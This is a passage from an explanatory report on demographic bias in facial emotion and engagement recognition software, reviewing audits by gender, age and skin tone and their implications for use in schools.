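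The Institute did not blame VU Amsterdam for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information. An institution buying such software today would find it harder to justify skipping a test, because it has time to run one and the Louisville study shows what to look for.

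## What audits have found by gender and age

Gender differences are clearest in the emotions that software reports for women and men. Gaps in overall accuracy are smaller and less consistent. Software loses some accuracy on posed pictures of children and does little better than guessing on videos of children reacting naturally.

### Angry men and happy women

Many systems learn from web pictures in which labellers saw more anger in men and more happiness in women. In *Less can be more*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024) counted the labels in AffectNet, which has nearly equal numbers of women and men. Women make up 60% of the faces labelled "happy" but 28% of those labelled "angry".

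LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images used to train image generators, shows the same pattern. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) used software to estimate the gender, age, race and emotion of 79,902 faces from the collection. They measured each association on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. The score was 0.42 for men and anger, and 0.19 for women and happiness. If, for example, 60% of all the faces were male, a score of 0 would mean that 60% of the angry faces were male, and a score of 1 would mean that all of them were. A score of 0.42 would mean that about 77% were male, which is 42% of the way from 60% to 100%.

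The researchers found weak links overall between emotions and demographic groups, with the strongest for gender. They analyzed a collection of images, so their results do not show how accurate any product is. The emotion labels also came from software that matches AffectNet's own labels only 66% of the time and may itself have learned to associate anger with men.

*Less can be more* tested the effects of gender imbalance in training data by training networks on altered versions of AffectNet. Networks trained without pictures of one gender still recognised that gender's expressions fairly well. Skewing the gender balance among pictures of one emotion did more harm, mainly to recognition of that emotion.

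### Stereotyped outputs and accuracy

Software can favour one label for girls and still be about as accurate for them as for boys. Suppose 40 of 100 girls and 40 of 100 boys are happy. The software labels 50 girls happy, 38 of them correctly, and 36 boys, 32 of them correctly. It is therefore right about 86 girls and 88 boys. But it recognises 95% of the happy girls and only 80% of the happy boys, and it wrongly labels 12 girls happy, compared with 4 boys. A school that used the readings to find pupils who need help would overlook three times as many girls as boys because of these false "happy" labels.

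*Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with engagement scores. The researchers used DAiSEE, a public set of 9,068 ten-second videos of online learners. Labellers most often rated men's engagement "high" and women's "very high". A network trained on these labels rated 43% of the women and 23% of the men "very high". The researchers then retrained it to rely less on features that reveal gender. The table gives F1 scores before and after retraining.

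| Engagement label | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| High | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Very high | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Retraining cut the gap for "very high" from 0.22 to 0.08, almost entirely by worsening the results for women. Overall accuracy fell from 55% to 48%, about what the software would achieve by rating everyone "high". Thiering and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the labellers overrated the women or the women really were more engaged. If the labellers overrated them, some of the lost accuracy is only lost agreement with biased labels, but if the women really were more engaged, the retrained software underrates engaged women.

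The original network did not correctly identify any student with low or very low engagement. This matters more to a school than the gender gap, because those are the students a teacher would want to know about.

Direct tests of accuracy have had mixed results. Domnich and Anbarjafari (2021), in *Responsible AI*, trained six networks on videos of 50 people showing six emotions and tested them separately on women and men. Only some of the networks were biased, and the gender with better results varied by emotion. They also cite an earlier study in which overall accuracy for women and men differed by 3%. With only 50 people, one or two unusually expressive participants could change the result for an emotion.

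*Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) came closer to school conditions, using face video and smartwatch data from 57 students in real educational sessions. Experts had rated each student's attention from 1 to 5, and the software predicted those ratings. The best model was wrong by 0.283 points on average, and its error differed by only 0.015 points between women and men. But predicting the average rating every time would have given an error of 0.312, so the model was only slightly better than that. The test group was also small, with six women and three men.

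General-purpose AI models may behave differently. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* found that ChatGPT-4's mistakes in reading emotions from pictures were spread equally across the sexes. Newer models have since replaced ChatGPT-4, so the result is weak evidence about current products.

### Non-binary students

These studies sort everyone into women and men, so they provide no accuracy figures for non-binary people. In several of them, software assigns gender based on the face. *Less can be more* acknowledges that the assigned gender may not match a person's own identity, and *Unmasking LAION-5B* lists the same limitation. If a product often misreads a non-binary student, the errors are averaged into the results for whichever gender the software assigned.

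An audit can let students state their own gender, describe it in their own words, or decline to answer. A single school will usually have too few non-binary students to calculate a meaningful error rate, but a vendor could combine results from several schools. Each school could still review individual errors with students who want to report them.

### Why results for adults may not hold for children

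A child's eyes and forehead take up more of the face than an adult's, and the jaw takes up less. Children may also move their faces differently. *Emotion Classification of Children Expressions* (2024) cites research in which adults, especially men, showed more vertical facial movement than children, and a comparison in which children's expressions were weaker and harder to tell apart. Software trained on adult faces may therefore misjudge a six-year-old's surprise, because the child's mouth may drop less.

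Children are almost absent from collections like those that Hosseini and colleagues used, so most systems have had little data from which to learn the difference. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, checked the documented training data of five widely used models and found no collection of children's faces in any of them.

Collecting more pictures of children raises ethical problems. Parents have to consent for young children, and a child who later objects cannot recall copies that researchers have already downloaded. Recording genuine fear or distress means either causing it or filming a child who needs comfort. Posed pictures avoid this problem but are a poor guide to how children behave in lessons.

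### The 2025 study of age bias

Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) focused on older people in *Bridging the gap in FER* but also included children in their tests, using three age bands (under 18, 18 to 59, and 60 and over). They trained three networks on 257,168 AffectNet pictures, with ages estimated by software, and tested them on frontal pictures taken in controlled conditions.

The researchers then tried three ways of reducing the age gaps. The first, age-weighted training, gives more weight to errors on rare combinations of age and emotion. The second trains the network to estimate age as well as emotion, and the third gives it the person's age along with the picture. The table shows average F1 scores for standard and age-weighted training.

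| Network and training | Under 18 | 18 to 59 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, standard | 0.778 | 0.831 | 0.733 |
| MobileNetV3, age-weighted | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.762 |
| Swin Transformer, standard | 0.744 | 0.826 | 0.754 |
| Swin Transformer, age-weighted | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.804 |
| ConvNeXt, standard | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.753 |
| ConvNeXt, age-weighted | 0.770 | 0.852 | 0.814 |

With standard training, the networks scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower on children than on adults under 60. This is the closest thing to a measured drop in performance from adults to children, but most of the children's pictures came from different collections, which may explain part of the gap. The networks often mistook children's fear for surprise, and their sadness and anger for a neutral expression. In a school, the second mistake could lead staff to overlook the pupils who most need attention.

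The three methods mainly helped older people. Scores for people over 60 rose in eight of the nine combinations of network and method, but scores for children and for younger adults each fell in five. ConvNeXt with age-weighted training had the best overall average, but its gap between children and younger adults grew from about 0.06 to 0.08. Children gained most with the Swin Transformer that also estimated age, where their score rose from 0.744 to 0.781, with a small gain for younger adults and almost no change for older ones. So children's scores can rise without lowering those of other groups, but the same method lowered children's scores on MobileNetV3. None of the methods fixed the confusion between fear and surprise.

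The age bands are also too wide for a school. Mai, the invented fourteen-year-old, is in the same band as a seven-year-old, so a good average for under-18s could hide poor results for either of them.

### Five models tested on children's faces

Hallmen and colleagues tested their five models on four collections of children's pictures and two of children's videos. The table compares accuracy on AffectNet, whose pictures mostly show adults, with accuracy on two of the child collections. RaFD contains posed studio portraits, and CAFE contains more varied portraits of children aged 2 to 8.

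| Model | AffectNet, mostly adults | RaFD, posed children | CAFE, ages 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoNet | 59% | 96% | 63% |
| EmotiEffLib | 68% | 95% | 64% |
| DDAMFN++ | 64% | 96% | 64% |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 56% | 89% | 49% |
| LibreFace | 44% | 66% | 58% |

The same model scored 96% on the studio portraits of children and about 63% on CAFE, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the higher figure by choosing the portraits. These figures do not isolate the effect of age, because the collections differ in much more than age, and two of the models did better on CAFE than on AffectNet. Untrained adults correctly name the expressions in CAFE only 66% of the time, so some of the difficulty comes from the pictures themselves.

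The models were also less accurate when a child's mouth was open. Their average accuracy on CAFE was 69% for faces with closed mouths and 46% for faces with open mouths. The mix of expressions differed between the two sets, but a gap of 10 to 21 percentage points remained after the researchers corrected for that. When the models misclassified an open-mouthed face, they labelled it as surprise 65% of the time. Children open their mouths to answer questions, sing and yawn, so the software would have many chances to make this mistake during a lesson.

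Gender made no clear difference to accuracy in this audit. Accuracy was lowest for South Asian children of any racial group (53%, compared with 61% for White and 60% for Black children), but the audit included only ten South Asian children.

The videos are the best guide to classroom use because they show children reacting, moving and talking. On one video collection, the five models were right 30% to 42% of the time, while always answering "happy" would have been right 34% of the time. On the other, their average AUC was between 0.54 and 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. The models judged single frames, so software that follows movement over time may do better, but its vendor would have to show this on children.

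### Whether retraining helps

Hallmen and colleagues also improved the results by retraining only the last layer of each network, which turns facial features into emotion labels, on a mix of adults' and children's pictures. Accuracy on children the networks had not seen rose by 21 to 27 points on CAFE and by 13 to 28 points on another large collection. Accuracy on adults fell by at most 1.5 points. Pictures of 10 to 25 children were enough for most of the gain.

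But the improvement did not carry over to new collections. When the researchers trained the last layer on three child collections and tested it on the fourth, the average gain was at most 5 points, and two models got worse. A product tuned on children elsewhere may therefore work little better for a particular school. The school might have to supply labelled pictures of its own pupils, taken with its own cameras, which would again raise the problems of consent and storage.

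Fragkiadakis and colleagues had similarly disappointing results with their attention model. During training, they added a penalty for unequal errors between groups, and they chose its strength using one set of students. The table shows the gap in average error between groups for those students and for others whose data was not used to develop the model.

| Gap between groups | Before, students used for tuning | After, students used for tuning | Before, new students | After, new students |
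|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Age | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.126 | 0.150 |

The gender gap shrank by three quarters among the students used for tuning but grew among the new students, so a vendor could claim a large improvement by reporting only the first group. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only nine new students, and only one was over 26. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the students divided differently, they again found no consistent benefit. A school should ask for results on students not used in training or tuning.

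### When groups overlap

Software can be equally accurate for girls and boys, for darker and lighter skin, and for younger and older pupils, yet still be inaccurate for young dark-skinned girls. In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 clips, the software is right 80% of the time overall.

| Pupils | Clips | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger girls, darker skin | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Younger boys, darker skin | 80 | 70 | 88% |
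| Younger girls, lighter skin | 80 | 70 | 88% |
| Younger boys, lighter skin | 320 | 250 | 78% |
| Older pupils, same mix of groups | 500 | 400 | 80% in every group |

Among younger pupils, the software correctly reads 80 of 100 clips of girls and 320 of 400 clips of boys, or 80% for both. The totals are the same for darker and lighter skin, and accuracy for older pupils is also 80%. An audit that checked gender, skin tone and age one at a time would find no gap. Even comparing younger girls with younger boys would show none, because the software's high accuracy for lighter-skinned girls offsets its low accuracy for darker-skinned girls.

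With only 20 clips, the 95% confidence interval around the 50% runs from about 28% to 72%. The auditor should collect more clips of young dark-skinned girls before the school relies on the software.

Published audits rarely report results for combinations of demographic traits among schoolchildren. Hallmen and colleagues report results by race, gender and age separately. Yoder-Himes and colleagues combined skin tone with sex in their study of exam software, but their students were all at university.

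A vendor might try to fill such gaps with computer-generated faces. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) produced 56,000 faces with eight image generators and found that young Black women made up only 1.3% of them on average, a quarter of the share an unbiased generator would produce. Requests for negative emotions such as sadness and fear shifted the results towards White, middle-aged men. Training on these faces could therefore add the stereotypes the vendor wanted to remove. The vendor would have to specify the age, gender and skin tone of each face and then test the software on real children.

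### Ages and settings without an audit

No published audit appears to compare the accuracy of emotion readings by gender and age in ordinary lessons at nursery, primary or secondary schools. The closest tests leave out important parts of each setting.

| Setting | Closest tests | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nursery | Portraits from age 2, and videos of infants with adults | Children in a group |
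| Primary lessons | Portraits, and videos of children's reactions | Lessons |
| Secondary lessons | Portraits of pupils aged 10 to 17, and Fragkiadakis and colleagues' recordings | Separate results for under-18s in lessons |
| Online lessons | Thiering and colleagues' test on DAiSEE | Results by age |
| Remote school exams | The Louisville study of university students | Pupils under 18 |

*Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds* tested Baby FaceReader 9, a commercial product designed for babies, on 58 infants. The software distinguished positive expressions from all others fairly well (an AUC of 0.81) but could not reliably tell negative expressions from neutral ones (0.58), so it would be of little use to a nursery that wanted to know when a baby was upset.

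Fragkiadakis and colleagues' youngest age group is 13 to 20, which mixes secondary pupils with undergraduates. They also had to leave out race, because their software classified about 95% of the students as White. A secondary school therefore cannot use the study to predict how well the software would work for its fourteen-year-olds, let alone for dark-skinned girls of that age.
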